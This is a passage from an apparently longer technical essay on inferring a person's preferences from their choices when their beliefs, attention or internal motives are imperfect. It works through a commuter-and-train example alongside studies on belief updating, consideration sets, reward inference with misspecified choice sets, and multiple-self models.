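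Grether's full formula also puts a power on the prior odds:

odds(A | E) = ℓ^c × odds(A)^α

This is an example of Armstrong's second form. When α is less than 1, the person gives too little weight to her prior beliefs, a bias called base-rate neglect. This bias can shift the observer's conclusion in the opposite direction. If the commuter has c = 1 and α = 0.5, the warning raises her odds of a delay to 9 × √(1/4) = 4.5, and the train is worth only 0.18. If she boards it anyway, she must dislike driving more than an exact Bayesian would need to in order to make the same choice.

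Over many mornings, the observer may be able to tell a commuter who misses some warnings from one who underreacts to every one. Suppose v is 0.5. If she misses half the warnings and reacts correctly to the rest, she drives on about half of the mornings with a warning. If she notices every warning but has c = 0.5, the train is always worth 0.571 after a warning, so she never drives. Noise in her choices makes the two patterns harder to tell apart.

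Neither limit can account for Record B, in which she also drives on a morning without a warning. That drive still requires v > 0.8, and after a warning the train is worth 4/(4 + 9^c), which is at most 0.8 for every c ≥ 0. An f that drops the warning is the case c = 0, so it can't account for Record B either.

This argument assumes that a delay is the only thing she could learn about from the warning. If the observer adds traffic to the example, f can explain Record B. Suppose she reasons that other passengers will drive and the roads will be busy, but doesn't draw the obvious conclusion that her train will be late. After a warning, she still values the train at 0.8, but she values driving at, say, 0.7 instead of the usual 0.9. So she takes the train when there is a warning and drives when there isn't.

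### What experiments have found

Researchers have measured u in many laboratory experiments. In the usual design, participants learn the contents of two containers, such as bags of poker chips or decks of cards. The experimenter picks a container at random, draws from it, and asks how likely each container is to be the source. The prior odds and ℓ are known, and the experimenter pays for accuracy, so participants' preferences hardly matter.

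A review by Benjamin (2019) covers 500 treatments of this kind from 21 papers and concludes that underreaction is by far the more common error and gets worse as the evidence gets stronger. But the papers that showed people a single draw used fairly strong evidence. In those papers, the more common colour made up at least 60 per cent of a container, so ℓ was at least 1.5.

In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) also tested weaker evidence. They showed 500 people a single card from one of two decks, one with more spades and one with more diamonds, and varied the mix so that ℓ ranged from 1.02 to about 20. The decks held 337 or 1,665 cards, which made exact calculation difficult. Almost everyone updated their beliefs in the right direction. If strength is measured by the logarithm of ℓ, participants on average treated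 very weak evidence as more than twice as strong as it was, and very strong evidence as about two-thirds as strong.

Their explanation is that people can easily tell which way evidence points but have only a rough idea of how strong it is. Someone who knows that her estimate is rough will adjust it towards a typical strength, so she overrates weak evidence and underrates strong evidence. In the version Augenblick and colleagues fitted, the average perceived strength is k × (ln ℓ)^β, with k = 0.88 and β = 0.76. They decisively rejected β = 1, the value at which people would get the relative strengths right and k would be Grether's constant c.

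The table applies the fitted formula to someone who responds like the average participant. Its last column gives the c that would produce the same reaction under the power form.

| True likelihood ratio, ℓ | Treated as | Equivalent c |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.16 | 1.55 |
| 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 0.81 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 7.6 | 0.68 |

So no single c describes these people. A researcher who estimated c from strong evidence alone, as most earlier studies did, would wrongly predict that people also underreact to weak evidence. If the commuter resembles the average participant, her train is worth 0.447 after a warning, and the mean of v inferred from Record A is 0.223. But the participants differed a great deal, and she may be very different from the average.

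In a follow-up with another 500 participants, Augenblick and colleagues used prior probabilities of a half, a third and a quarter, and found the same pattern. Overall, participants gave the prior 98 per cent of the weight it deserved, but they noticeably underweighted it when the evidence was strong. In a third study, which used basketball instead of cards, fans estimated a team's chance of winning before and after events in an imaginary game. They overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, when a basket is weak evidence about the result, and underreacted in the fourth, when it is strong evidence. The fans' position is closer to the commuter's, because nobody gave them any likelihoods.

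Other results suggest that ℓ alone can't determine how far a belief moves. When the two decks were not mirror images, β fell to 0.56, so the same strength of evidence had a different effect in a harder problem. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) likewise predicts overreaction in complex environments. *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2024) found that participants given the same information underreacted when they inferred the hidden state and overreacted when they forecast what would happen next. The same warning might therefore shift the commuter's belief too little about whether a signal has failed and too much about whether she will be late.

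Unlike the fitted curve, the power form has the advantage that its result doesn't depend on how a person divides up the evidence. Cripps studies rules with this property in *Divisible Updating*. For a u that depends only on ℓ, the property requires two independent messages with likelihood ratios ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ to have the same effect as one message with ratio ℓ₁ × ℓ₂, and the only continuous functions that satisfy this are powers of ℓ. Under the fitted curve, two independent messages with ℓ = 3 would together count as 6.6 if the commuter took them one at a time, while one message with ℓ = 9 counts as 5.0. Augenblick and colleagues found the reverse of this pattern, with people reacting less to several cards than to a single card of the same total strength. How evidence is divided apparently does affect people, in a way that neither formula describes.

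### Separating the update from the preference

The experimenters could measure u because they didn't have to infer v, but the observer at the station has to infer both u and v from the same choices.

He could look for the point at which the commuter changes her mind. Suppose her phone shows warnings of many different strengths. She takes the train after weak ones and drives after strong ones, and at some ℓ in between she is indifferent. There the train's probability of being punctual equals v, so her odds of a delay equal (1 − v)/v:

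u(ℓ) × prior odds = (1 − v)/v

Suppose that on ordinary mornings, with prior odds of 1 to 4, she switches at ℓ = 9. She may be reacting correctly, with v = 0.308, or treating the warning as if ℓ were 3, with v = 0.571. We can't tell from a single switching point whether she believes her phone and dislikes driving, or half believes it and doesn't mind driving.

Delays are more common on Mondays, when her prior odds are 1 to 2 and she switches at ℓ = 2.25. If u has the power form, the two switching points determine both c and v. The two sides of the condition are equal at each switching point, so 9^c/4 = 2.25^c/2. Rearranging gives 4^c = 2, so c = 0.5. Substituting this back gives (1 − v)/v = 3/4, so v = 4/7.

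Without the power form, Mondays don't help. For any v the observer likes, he can choose values of u that fit both switching points exactly:

| Value of driving, v | u(9) | u(2.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9.33 | 4.67 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 4/7 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 0.65 | 2.15 | 1.08 |

Collecting more switching points doesn't solve the problem, because each new ℓ brings a new unknown, u(ℓ). Even if he knew her choice for every strength of warning and every prior odds, he could only work out the product of u(ℓ) and v/(1 − v), because doubling both u(ℓ) for every ℓ and (1 − v)/v would leave all her choices the same.

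Assumptions weaker than the power form still narrow the range. If she never takes a warning as good news, u(2.25) is at least 1 and v is at most 0.67. If she also never overreacts, u(2.25) is at most 2.25 and v is at least 0.47, though the experiments give some reason to doubt this second assumption for weak warnings. Using the average participant's curve wouldn't be safe either, because it implies v = 0.45 from the ordinary mornings and v = 0.49 from the Mondays, and no single v would then fit her behaviour.

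A better approach is to watch her on mornings without a message. She then has no evidence to misjudge, so u drops out and she switches when the prior odds of a delay equal (1 − v)/v. Suppose these odds differ between days, she knows them, and she switches from train to car when they reach 3 to 4. Then v is 4/7, whatever the form of u. The observer can now use the mornings with warnings to calculate that u(9) = 3 and u(2.25) = 1.5, without assuming that u is a power function.

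This works only if he knows the odds she believes, not just those in the railway's statistics, and if v is the same on every day he compares. If she neglects base rates even when she has nothing else to think about, the error in her odds will again look like a preference.

### Errors that a Bayesian could make

Someone who seems to react too weakly to evidence may be reacting correctly given her own view of how strong the evidence is. Suppose the commuter is a perfect Bayesian who thinks warnings appear on 30 per cent of the mornings when her train is late and 10 per cent of the mornings when it isn't. For her ℓ is 3, and after a warning she reaches odds of 3 to 4, the same as someone who knows that ℓ is 9 and has c = 0.5. In Armstrong's terms, she is Q-rational with a mistaken Q.

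Shmaya and Yariv's result that any behaviour can fit standard updating relies on this freedom. In *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, Noor and Yang (2026) summarise the condition behind the result: a person's beliefs can come from Bayes' rule as long as her prior is a weighted average of the beliefs she might reach, with some weight on each. If a warning moves the commuter from 20 per cent to 43 per cent, the only requirement is that some other message would have taken her below 20 per cent, and the observer can always imagine such a message.

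The difference doesn't affect the inference about v. Both commuters value the train at 4/7 after a warning, so Record A implies the same thing about each of them. The difference matters when he wants to help, because evidence that the phone is usually right would correct a woman who underrates it, but a woman who underreacts to all evidence would underreact to that too.

Shmaya and Yariv's remedy is to restrict what people can plausibly believe about the information they receive, for example by generating it during the experiment. The card studies come close to this. Participants know the contents of both decks, and when both had the same mix of suits, making the card uninformative, 96 per cent of them answered exactly 50 per cent. Their other answers are therefore hard to attribute to a different opinion about the cards.

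Participants might still not believe the experimenter. Noor and Yang model such doubts in a person who otherwise follows Bayes' rule. She assigns probability τ to the message coming from the source she was told about and 1 − τ to it coming from some other source, so the likelihoods she uses are averages of the two sources' likelihoods, weighted by these probabilities.

In their example, you receive a text asking for money. A relative sends such a text with probability 2/3 when in need and 1/3 otherwise, and an acquaintance with probability 0.0002 when in need and 0.0001 otherwise. The likelihood ratio is 2 in both cases. If there is also a 1 per cent chance that a text comes from a fraudster who always asks for money, the ratio falls only to 1.97 for the relative but to 1.01 for the acquaintance. Almost every such text from an acquaintance is then fraudulent, so receiving one is almost no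 evidence of whether the acquaintance needs help.

Noor and Yang turn this into a test in which a message becomes much rarer but keeps the same likelihood ratio. Someone who trusts the source completely, or who follows Grether's rule, draws the same conclusion as before, but a distrustful person may not. Armstrong's first two forms of u can't represent the distrustful person because they don't depend on how rare a message is, but his third form can. Distrust may be common. Noor and Yang cite an experiment by Hu (2026) in which 95 per cent of subjects behaved as if they were not completely sure how their information had arisen.

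Outside the laboratory nobody knows the true likelihoods, so Augenblick and colleagues used a different test for betting and financial markets. A Bayesian with accurate expectations changes her mind only because she learns something, so her uncertainty must fall by a matching amount on average. They measure the movement of a belief by adding up its squared changes, and uncertainty by p(1 − p), where p is the probability she gives to an event. If she starts at 50 per cent and then learns the answer, her uncertainty falls by 0.25 and her belief moves by 0.25. If she first drifts to 70 per cent and back, she adds 0.08 to the movement without learning anything more. Any single sequence may contain such a detour, but if movement greatly exceeds the fall in uncertainty over thousands of events, people are overreacting.

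In data from about 260,000 sporting events and 20 years of stock options, beliefs moved too much when the outcome was still far off and news meant little. They tended to move too little near the end, when news meant a lot, as in the card experiments. But, as in Molavi's example, the test works only if people's expectations are right on average.

### When the person knows more than the observer

The observer may also have missed something the commuter knew, such as the neighbour's news about the broken signal. A sensible choice can then look careless or inconsistent.

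Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a medical example. Doctors always choose the right treatment, which is A for the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and B for the rest. Because the hospital's data leave out blood pressure, an observer who applies ordinary IRL to the data will conclude that B is the better treatment and that doctors get it wrong a quarter of the time.

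Benac and colleagues ask how much information would have to be missing for the doctors' decisions to be the best ones. They first find the single reward function that best explains all the recorded decisions. They then keep that function fixed and add small adjustments for each patient, with a penalty on their size, until the decisions look close to optimal. The total size of the adjustments measures how much information the data may lack.

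In simulations where the researchers knew what they had hidden, the measure rose with the amount of hidden information, as it should. When one hidden fact determined whether an agent turned left or right, the adjustments had an average size of 1.2. They were about the same size when that fact determined two turns, and rose to 2.7 when each turn depended on a separate hidden fact. In a simulated cancer treatment, they grew from 0.54 to 1.65 as the researchers hid more of the patient's condition.

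Benac and colleagues also studied real decisions about low blood pressure in intensive care. With all 14 recorded clinical measurements and the time, ordinary IRL matched 63 per cent of the clinicians' decisions, and the adjustments raised this to 89 per cent. The average adjustment was 5.6, compared with 13.7 when the method used only the time. The remaining 5.6 may reflect things that clinicians saw at the bedside but nobody recorded, or it may reflect mistakes. Benac and colleagues assume that the clinicians are experts who act almost optimally, but acknowledge that someone who trusts the data more than the clinicians could attribute the adjustments to mistakes instead.

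The same question about Record B has an exact answer. Suppose the commuter is an exact Bayesian who had news that the observer didn't. If v is just under 0.308, her choice on the morning of the warning requires no hidden news, but her drive on the other morning requires bad news about the train with a likelihood ratio of at least 9. If v is just over 0.8, her drive requires no hidden news, but on the morning of the warning she must have had good news strong enough to cancel it, again a factor of 9. If v is 4/7, a factor of 3 on each morning is enough. For every v between 0.308 and 0.8, the smallest factors that explain the two choices have a product of 9. The observer can therefore calculate how much news he must have missed, but he can't use that to work out where v lies in this range.

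Record A poses a similar problem. The commuter may have boarded the train because she missed the warning, or because she had just heard that the line was running again. Either way, she thought the train was likely to be on time, so an observer who assumes that she believed the warning will underestimate how much she likes driving. But a helper should tell her about the delay only if she missed the warning. If she had heard that the line was running again, telling her would send her to her car because of a delay that was already over.

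## Actions the person never considers

A person can believe a warning, weigh it correctly and still take the train because no other option occurred to her. *Model of human (ir)rationality* represents this with g, which gives the actions that occur to her given what she has observed. Armstrong argues that people stick to the actions that come most easily to mind, and that most possible actions are literally inconceivable to them.

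The function g rules out policies. With two kinds of morning and two actions, the commuter has four policies if she never randomises. Suppose the car never comes to mind after a warning, perhaps because the warning opens an app that lists later trains and she starts choosing among them. That leaves two policies. She can take the train every morning, or take it after a warning and drive otherwise.

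In Record A, she takes the train on the morning of a warning. Under this g she would have done so whatever driving was worth to her, so the record has probability 1 for every v, and the observer's posterior is the same as his prior, with a mean of 0.5. Record B adds a morning without a warning, on which she drives. No v could produce this pattern under the exact Bayesian map, but it is one of the two policies possible under g. On the second morning she did compare the car with a train worth 0.8, so v is above 0.8, and its posterior mean is 0.9.

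Under this explanation, the first morning no longer counts as evidence, because a person can't reject an option she never considered. If she had merely missed the warning, she would still have compared the car with the train, and Record A would have ruled out values of v above 0.8.

If the observer thinks it equally likely that the car did or didn't come to mind, Record A lowers his mean for v to 0.42. Whether further mornings help him depends on why he is unsure. If the car comes to mind on a random half of the mornings with a warning, a woman who would rather drive after a warning would take the train on ten such mornings in a row only once in 1,024 times, so after ten train journeys he can be almost certain that v is below 0.308. If instead there is a 50 per cent chance that she never thinks of the car after a warning, his mean stays at 0.42 however long he watches.

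### What a change of mind reveals

Marketing researchers call the options that a person weighs up her consideration set. In economics, Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, asked what an observer can infer about preferences when he sees the available options and the choice, but not the consideration set. If the set can be anything, he can infer nothing, as with an unrestricted g, so they add one condition. Write S for the menu of available options, S \ x for the same menu without x, and Γ(S) for the options she considers. Γ is an **attention filter** if

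Γ(S) = Γ(S \ x) whenever x is not in Γ(S)

Under this condition, removing an option she overlooked doesn't change what she considers. Someone who doesn't know that a bus exists won't notice when the company withdraws it. The condition also holds for many shortcuts, such as looking only at the first page of search results or the three cheapest suppliers. It holds even for someone who decides sensibly which options are worth inspecting, unless she can learn something about them from the menu itself.

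The condition implies that if she chooses x from a menu, and chooses something else when y is removed, then she prefers x to y. Her choice could change only if her consideration set changed, so she must have noticed y and still chosen x. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that this rule, applied repeatedly, gives everything that choices reveal about preferences under their condition. For example, if the rule implies that she prefers x to y and y to z, then she prefers x to z.

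Suppose a bus also runs to the commuter's office. On a morning with no warning she can take the train, the car or the bus, and she drives. On another such morning the bus drivers are on strike, and she takes the train. These choices violate the weak axiom of revealed preference. But removing the bus changed her choice, so she had noticed the bus on the first morning. She still drove, so she prefers driving to taking the bus. If the observer knows that the bus is worth 0.4 to her, he learns that v is above 0.4.

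He still doesn't know whether she prefers the car to the train. She may prefer the car and have forgotten about it on the morning of the strike, or she may prefer the train and have overlooked it on the morning when the bus was running. Her choices fit both explanations, so v may be above or below 0.8.

Lleras and colleagues' theory of choice overload uses a different assumption about attention: people overlook options because there are too many, so a person who notices an option in a long menu still notices it when others are removed. The commuter chose the car from three options, so she must also have noticed it when there were two, and she took the train. Under this assumption, v is below 0.8, and the observer learns nothing about how she ranks the car against the bus. If both assumptions hold, v lies between 0.4 and 0.8.

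Choices can show that the attention-filter model is wrong. Suppose the commuter takes the bus when she has the car, the bus and a bicycle, but cycles when the car is at the garage. By the rule, she prefers the bus to the car, which contradicts the earlier conclusion. Masatlioglu and colleagues show that the model fits a complete set of choices exactly when the preferences inferred by the rule never form a circle like this one. Their formal test is a weakened version of the weak axiom, which requires a person to choose the best option in a group if removing that option would change her choice, but not otherwise.

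If the commuter never changes her mind, so that her choices satisfy the ordinary weak axiom, the rule reveals nothing about her preferences, because she may be comparing every option or may never consider anything except the one she takes. Masatlioglu and colleagues suggest adding data on attention, such as eye-tracking or records of which web pages a shopper opened. Another remedy is to assume that people always consider at least two options when two or more are available. Under that assumption, the commuter must have compared the train with the car on the morning of the strike, and the observer again concludes that v is between 0.4 and 0.8.

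The economists Bernheim and Rangel proposed a criterion that assumes nothing about attention and relies only on choices that never conflict. Under it, y is better for a person than x if she sometimes chooses y when x is available and never chooses x when y is available. Masatlioglu and colleagues built a case in which this gives the wrong answer. A shopper likes tea best, then cereal, rice and flour (the product names are added here), and visits only the first aisle of a shop, which holds at most two products. The shop puts flour and rice there whenever it has them. Cereal and flour come in boxes too large to share the aisle, and tea goes there only if there is space left.

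With everything in stock, the shopper sees flour and rice, and buys rice. When flour runs out, she sees rice and cereal, and buys cereal. When rice runs out too, she sees cereal and tea, and buys tea. She never buys cereal while the shop has flour, and she buys flour when those are the only two products, so Bernheim and Rangel's criterion ranks flour above cereal. The attention rule correctly ranks cereal above flour, because removing flour changed her choice from rice, which implies she prefers rice to flour, and removing rice changed her choice from cereal, which implies she prefers cereal to rice.

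Even a correct ranking may leave something out, because what people overlook can reflect what they want, as Masatlioglu and colleagues accept. The commuter may have stopped thinking about her car because she hates driving, in which case her forgetting it is evidence about v. Armstrong's g, like his f, can't represent this connection.

### When options come to mind at random

An attention filter says that the commuter either notices the car on a given menu or doesn't. Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic choice and consideration sets*, instead give each option a its own probability of coming to mind, γ(a). She picks the best of whatever comes to mind, so she chooses a if she thinks of it and doesn't think of anything better:

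P(a | S) = γ(a) × ∏ (1 − γ(b))

The product runs over every option b on the menu that she prefers to a. If nothing comes to mind, she takes a default, such as staying at home.

An observer who sees only one menu can't separate attention from preference here either. The table compares two women who behave identically when both the train and the car are available. One prefers the car but thinks of it on only 20 per cent of mornings, and of the train on 90 per cent. The other prefers the train, and thinks of it on 72 per cent of mornings and of the car on about 71 per cent.

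| Available | Choice | Prefers the car | Prefers the train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train and car | train | 72% | 72% |
| Train and car | car | 20% | 20% |
| Train and car | stays at home | 8% | 8% |
| Train only | train | 90% | 72% |
| Car only | car | 20% | 71% |

The two women behave differently when an option is removed. With the car at the garage, the woman who prefers driving takes the train more often, because on some mornings she would have considered both and chosen the car. The other woman takes the train exactly as often as before. In this model, removing an option changes how often someone chooses only the options ranked below it, so an observer can infer the ranking from these changes. Manzini and Mariotti prove that choice frequencies across menus uniquely determine both the ranking and the attention probabilities. They also show that no other random choice rule makes the effect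 of a removal both one-directional and independent of what else is on the menu.

An observer using the Boltzmann formula would wrongly infer that the first woman values the train more than the car, because she takes the train on 72 per cent of mornings. The observer would also predict that she would drive on 71 per cent of mornings if the line closed, but her car would still come to mind on only 20 per cent.

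That last figure shows a weakness in the attention model, since a closed line would probably make most people think harder about how to get to work. The model assumes that γ is the same for every menu, while an attention filter lets attention change when a noticed option disappears. Manzini and Mariotti can identify more than Masatlioglu and colleagues because they assume more, but they still identify only a ranking. To estimate v, the observer would have to repeat the comparison at different levels of train reliability and find the level at which the ranking reverses.

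### Choices that nobody has observed

The results above assume the observer knows what the person would choose from every menu, or from many of them. Ten options give 1,013 menus of two or more, and a real observer sees very few of these. In *Bounded rationality and limited data sets*, de Clippel and Rozen (2021) show that a theory can appear to explain every choice the observer has seen even though it couldn't have produced those choices.

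Their simplest example has three options. Suppose the commuter picks the train over the car, the car over the bus, and the bus over the train. Under one theory, she always picks an option that no other available option beats. This theory fits all three observations if the train beats the car, the car beats the bus, and the bus beats the train. But when all three are available, each one loses to another, so the theory leaves her with nothing to choose.

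The same thing can happen with limited attention, where it is harder to spot. In de Clippel and Rozen's example there are five options, which might be five ways to get to work:

| Available | Choice |
|---|---|
| train, bicycle | bicycle |
| bicycle, walking | walking |
| train, bus, car | car |
| train, car, bicycle | train |
| bus, car, bicycle | bus |
| bus, bicycle, walking | bicycle |

Removing the car from the fourth menu gives the first and changes the choice from the train to the bicycle. By the attention-filter rule, this person prefers the train to the car. Removing the bus from the last menu gives the second and changes the choice from the bicycle to walking, so she prefers the bicycle to the bus. There is a single ranking, with a consideration set for each of the six menus, that satisfies the theory on these menus.

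The six choices imply a contradiction about what she would do with only the bus and the car. She took the car from the third menu even though she prefers the train, so she must have overlooked the train. Removing an option she overlooked doesn't change her choice, so she would still take the car. But she took the bus from the fifth menu even though she prefers the bicycle, so she must have overlooked the bicycle, and by the same reasoning she would still take the bus. No attention filter can therefore produce these choices, although they would have passed earlier tests, which used only the observed menus.

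De Clippel and Rozen call choices consistent with a theory only if someone who obeyed the theory on every possible menu could have made them. Armstrong's definition has a similar requirement, because μ returns a whole policy, which must include an action for situations the observer never sees. An observer has not shown that his model is consistent if he invents a separate g for each morning in his record without checking that they belong to one function that also covers other mornings.

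Some theories make this check easy. Under choice overload, each conflict between a choice from a long menu and a choice from a shorter one reveals a definite preference, and the observer only has to check that these preferences don't form a cycle. The check is also easy under triggered rationality, where the most noticeable option on the menu determines which of several rankings the person uses. In both cases the observer can build a ranking from the top down, at each step picking an option that the data don't require him to rank below another remaining option.

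Limited attention is harder to test because the data can show that one of two things is true without showing which. The third and fifth menus in the table imply that she prefers either the car to the train or the bus to the bicycle. With many such either-or conclusions, the observer may have to try a huge number of combinations. De Clippel and Rozen prove that testing limited attention is NP-hard, so no method is likely to be fast for every data set. They prove the same for shortlisting, in which a person eliminates some options by one criterion and picks from the rest by another.

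The observer can resolve this difficulty if he can collect the right data. For limited attention, it is enough to see what she chooses from the options that two conflicting menus share, which in the example are the bus and the car. For shortlisting, he needs her choice from every pair of options, and from every set of three whose pairwise choices form a cycle.

A theory that passes a proper test may still be wrong, because different ways of choosing can produce the same choices. *Limited attention models choice behavioral equivalence* (Carpentiere and Petralia, 2025) reinterprets many models of bounded rationality as limited consideration with particular features. A record of choices that fits a limited-consideration model therefore doesn't prove that the person overlooked anything.

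### Robots that assume the wrong options

A machine that infers rewards must also assume which options a person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies what happens when that assumption is wrong. In one example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping caught her eye, and never notices a cheaper packet with more peanuts in it. A robot that assumes she compared the two will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

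The robot will discover its error if the person chooses something it thought she couldn't choose. Freedman and colleagues sorted the cases where that doesn't happen by how her set of options differed from the robot's, and by whether she considered the best option in the two sets combined.

In one study, simulated people crossed four grids of 20 by 20 squares, some of which contained lava. Each person chose the best route from a randomly generated set, and the robot inferred how much that person cared about avoiding lava and saving time. Regret is the reward lost, measured by the person's true reward function, when the robot assumes the wrong set of routes instead of the right one. It can be negative because a wrong assumption sometimes happens to make the robot's inference more accurate.

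| Class | Did the person consider the best option? | The robot's assumed set | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | yes | omits some of her options | 0.04 |
| A2 | yes | adds options she didn't consider | −0.04 |
| A3 | yes | does both | −0.001 |
| B2 | no | adds options she didn't consider | 0.228 |
| B3 | no | does both | 2.059 |

In every class the median regret was zero, so the wrong set often made no difference to what the robot did. Swapping the person's set with the robot's turns A1 into A2, and A2 into A1. Freedman and colleagues prove that such errors cancel out on average if each pair of sets is as likely as its reverse and the person would make the same choice from either set.

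B3 did by far the most harm. In the worst cases, the person had only bad routes to choose from, and her choice was worse than everything else in the robot's set. One simulated person chose between two long routes through lava and took the one with slightly less of it. The robot believed she had turned down shorter routes with less lava, and concluded that she liked lava and long journeys. The mean depends heavily on a few extreme cases, though. With 24 simulations in each class, the worst one, with a regret of 24.7, accounts for about half the mean.

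Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err on the side of assuming too many options, which makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. The commuter shows the limits of that advice. Suppose she never thought of the car in Record A, but the observer assumes that she did. He has added an option, so his error belongs to A2 if v is below 0.308 and to B2 if it is above. In B2, a person who considered at least two routes can't have chosen the worst route in the observer's set, because the set also contains one that she rejected. But the commuter considered only the train, so the train can be the worst route in the set.

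On the next morning with a warning, a helper who knows she never thought of the car will use his mean of 0.5 and send her by car. A helper who assumes she rejected it will use a mean of 0.154 and put her on the train, which is worth 0.308. If v is 0.7, his mistake leaves her 0.39 worse off. If v is 0.2, she gains 0.11. Averaged over all values of v between 0 and 1, she loses 0.19. The errors don't cancel because they all run in the same direction, since the observer always adds an option she overlooked.

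An experiment with a more realistic bias supports the same conclusion. Freedman and colleagues simulated a person who considered only routes that ended at the goal, as people might if they took "goal" to mean the end of the journey. The best route avoided the lava but never reached the goal, so the person did not consider it. The robot's set differed from the person's only by including that route, yet the regret was 0.666. The researchers acknowledge that their random sets were unrealistic, and planned to base later ones on actual human biases. Banerjee and colleagues' 2025 driving simulations model habits of attention, but the simulated drivers overlook objects on the road rather than actions they could take.

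Freedman and colleagues also suggest that a robot could check its assumptions with the person. The onlooker at the station could simply mention the car to the commuter on the next morning when there is a warning. If she believes the warning and still boards the train, she has turned the car down, so v is below 0.308. If she goes home for her keys, v is above 0.308.

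## Several agents inside one person

Suppose the onlooker mentions the car, and the commuter believes the warning and would rather drive. She still boards the train because she has taken it every day for ten years. He will wrongly conclude that driving is worth less than 0.308 to her. Her habit and her judgement favour different actions, and a model with a single reward function can't represent the conflict.

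Armstrong's definition therefore allows several agents, A_0 to A_n, inside one person, each with its own rewards and way of updating. Armstrong has in mind conflicts such as those between short-term and long-term wishes, or between system 1 (fast and automatic) and system 2 (slow and deliberate). Separate agents can also explain why people update some beliefs better than others, since one agent might ignore warnings while another believes them. But all the agents share the same available actions, g, so taking the car can't occur to one agent and not to another. If a habit agent keeps taking the train, the reason must be its rewards or its beliefs.

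The weighting function L, which turns the agents' verdicts into one action, can depend on the current observation and the person's history. Armstrong doesn't specify how L weighs the verdicts, so L could put one agent in control, choose the controlling agent at random, or add up the agents' values.

### Control, chance and compromise

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) give a model in which one agent takes control. A user watches a series of videos. Whenever a video appeals to system 1, she moves on to the next one automatically. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 also decides whether to open the app, taking into account what system 1 will do later.

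Suppose each video is worth 2 to system 2 until it has had enough, and 0 after that. It has had enough after five videos on average. Each video also takes up time that would be worth 1 to her elsewhere. Without system 1, she would watch five videos on average and gain 5. If three videos in four appeal to system 1, she watches three more than she wanted and gains only 2. If seven in eight do, she would watch seven more than she wanted and lose 2, so system 2 never opens the app. As more of the videos appeal to system 1, her sessions get longer and leave her worse off, until she suddenly quits. An observer who inferred greater enjoyment from longer sessions would be wrong even before she quit.

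Different agents can also control different types of decision. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), system 2 decides whether to use a service and system 1 decides for how long. For example, someone might put on calm music to work to, then let the service play whatever comes next.

Control can instead pass between agents at random. Manzini and Mariotti model a person with two preferences. *Choice via Dual Ownership* (Bhardwaj and LiCalzi, 2026) describes their model as a lottery between the two preferences, with odds that depend on the menu.

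Armstrong's L receives only an action from each agent. To sum the agents' values, it would need a number from each agent for every option, all in the same units.

The commuter example shows how much the choice of L matters. Here she has a habit agent that always favours the train and a Bayesian agent that updates correctly on warnings. The table shows how often she takes the train if driving is worth 0.9 to the Bayesian agent. In the last row, habit adds 0.3 to the value of the train.

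| How L works | Train after a warning | Train without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Habit takes control after a warning | 100% | 0% |
| Habit has control half the time, at random | 50% | 50% |
| The agents' values are added | 0% | 100% |

These versions of L also change what the observer learns from Record A, in which she takes the train after a warning. If habit always determines her choice after a warning, he learns nothing about v, and his mean for v stays at 0.5. If habit adds 0.3 to the value of the train, she boards it whenever v is below 0.608, and his mean is 0.304.

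If control is random, she takes the train for certain when v is below 0.308 and half the time when v is above it. Seeing her board raises his probability that v is below 0.308 from 0.308 to 0.471. The average of v is 0.154 in the lower range and 0.654 in the upper one, so his new mean is

0.471 × 0.154 + 0.529 × 0.654 ≈ 0.419

With only the Bayesian agent, the mean was 0.154.

In Record B she also drives on a morning without a warning. The habit agent never drives, so the Bayesian agent must have been in control that morning, and v must be above 0.8. The Bayesian agent would also have driven after the warning, so the habit agent must have been in control when she took the train. If control is random, the record has a probability of one quarter for every v above 0.8. If the habit agent is in control after warnings and only then, the probability is 1. The two mornings therefore favour the second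 account by only a factor of 4. If the pattern holds for 20 mornings of each kind, the factor grows to about a trillion.

Adding a fixed 0.3 for habit can't explain Record B, because v would have to be above 1.1 on one morning and below 0.608 on the other. No other fixed amount works either. Two sets of fixed values add up to a third set, so the commuter behaves like a single agent who likes trains more. To explain Record B, L would have to give habit enough extra weight after a warning to raise the train's value by at least another 0.492.

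With more than two options, adding values can also lead to an action that neither agent likes best. Suppose one agent values the train at 1, the bus at 0.7 and the car at 0, while another values the car at 1, the bus at 0.7 and the train at 0. The bus has the highest total, so she takes it, though she never would if either agent alone were in control. Bhardwaj and LiCalzi call such choices "unowned". In *Reason-based choice*, de Clippel and Eliaz model decisions as bargaining among a person's selves, and use this to explain why people tend to pick the intermediate option in a set.

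### How much several agents can explain

A rule that puts habit in control after warnings fits Record B perfectly, but the observer made up the rule after seeing the record. With enough agents and enough freedom in choosing L, he could have fitted almost any record.

Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, work out how many agents, each with its own ranking of the options, are needed to explain one person's choices. They consider the person's choices from every possible menu drawn from N options, and look for a set of rankings in which each choice is the best available option according to at least one ranking. One ranking is enough if the choices satisfy the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which requires that someone who picks an option from a menu also picks it from every smaller menu that still contains it. Kalai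 and colleagues prove that N − 1 rankings are enough for any pattern of choices.

Two rankings can therefore explain any pattern of choices among three options. The commuter violates IIA because she drives when the train, the car and the bus are all available, but takes the train when the bus drivers are on strike. If she also chooses the car over the bus and the train over the bus when only those two are available, one agent might rank the car first, the train second and the bus third, and the other might rank them in the reverse order.

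| Available | Choice | Agent in control |
|---|---|---|
| train, car, bus | car | car lover |
| train, car | train | bus lover |
| car, bus | car | car lover |
| train, bus | train | car lover |

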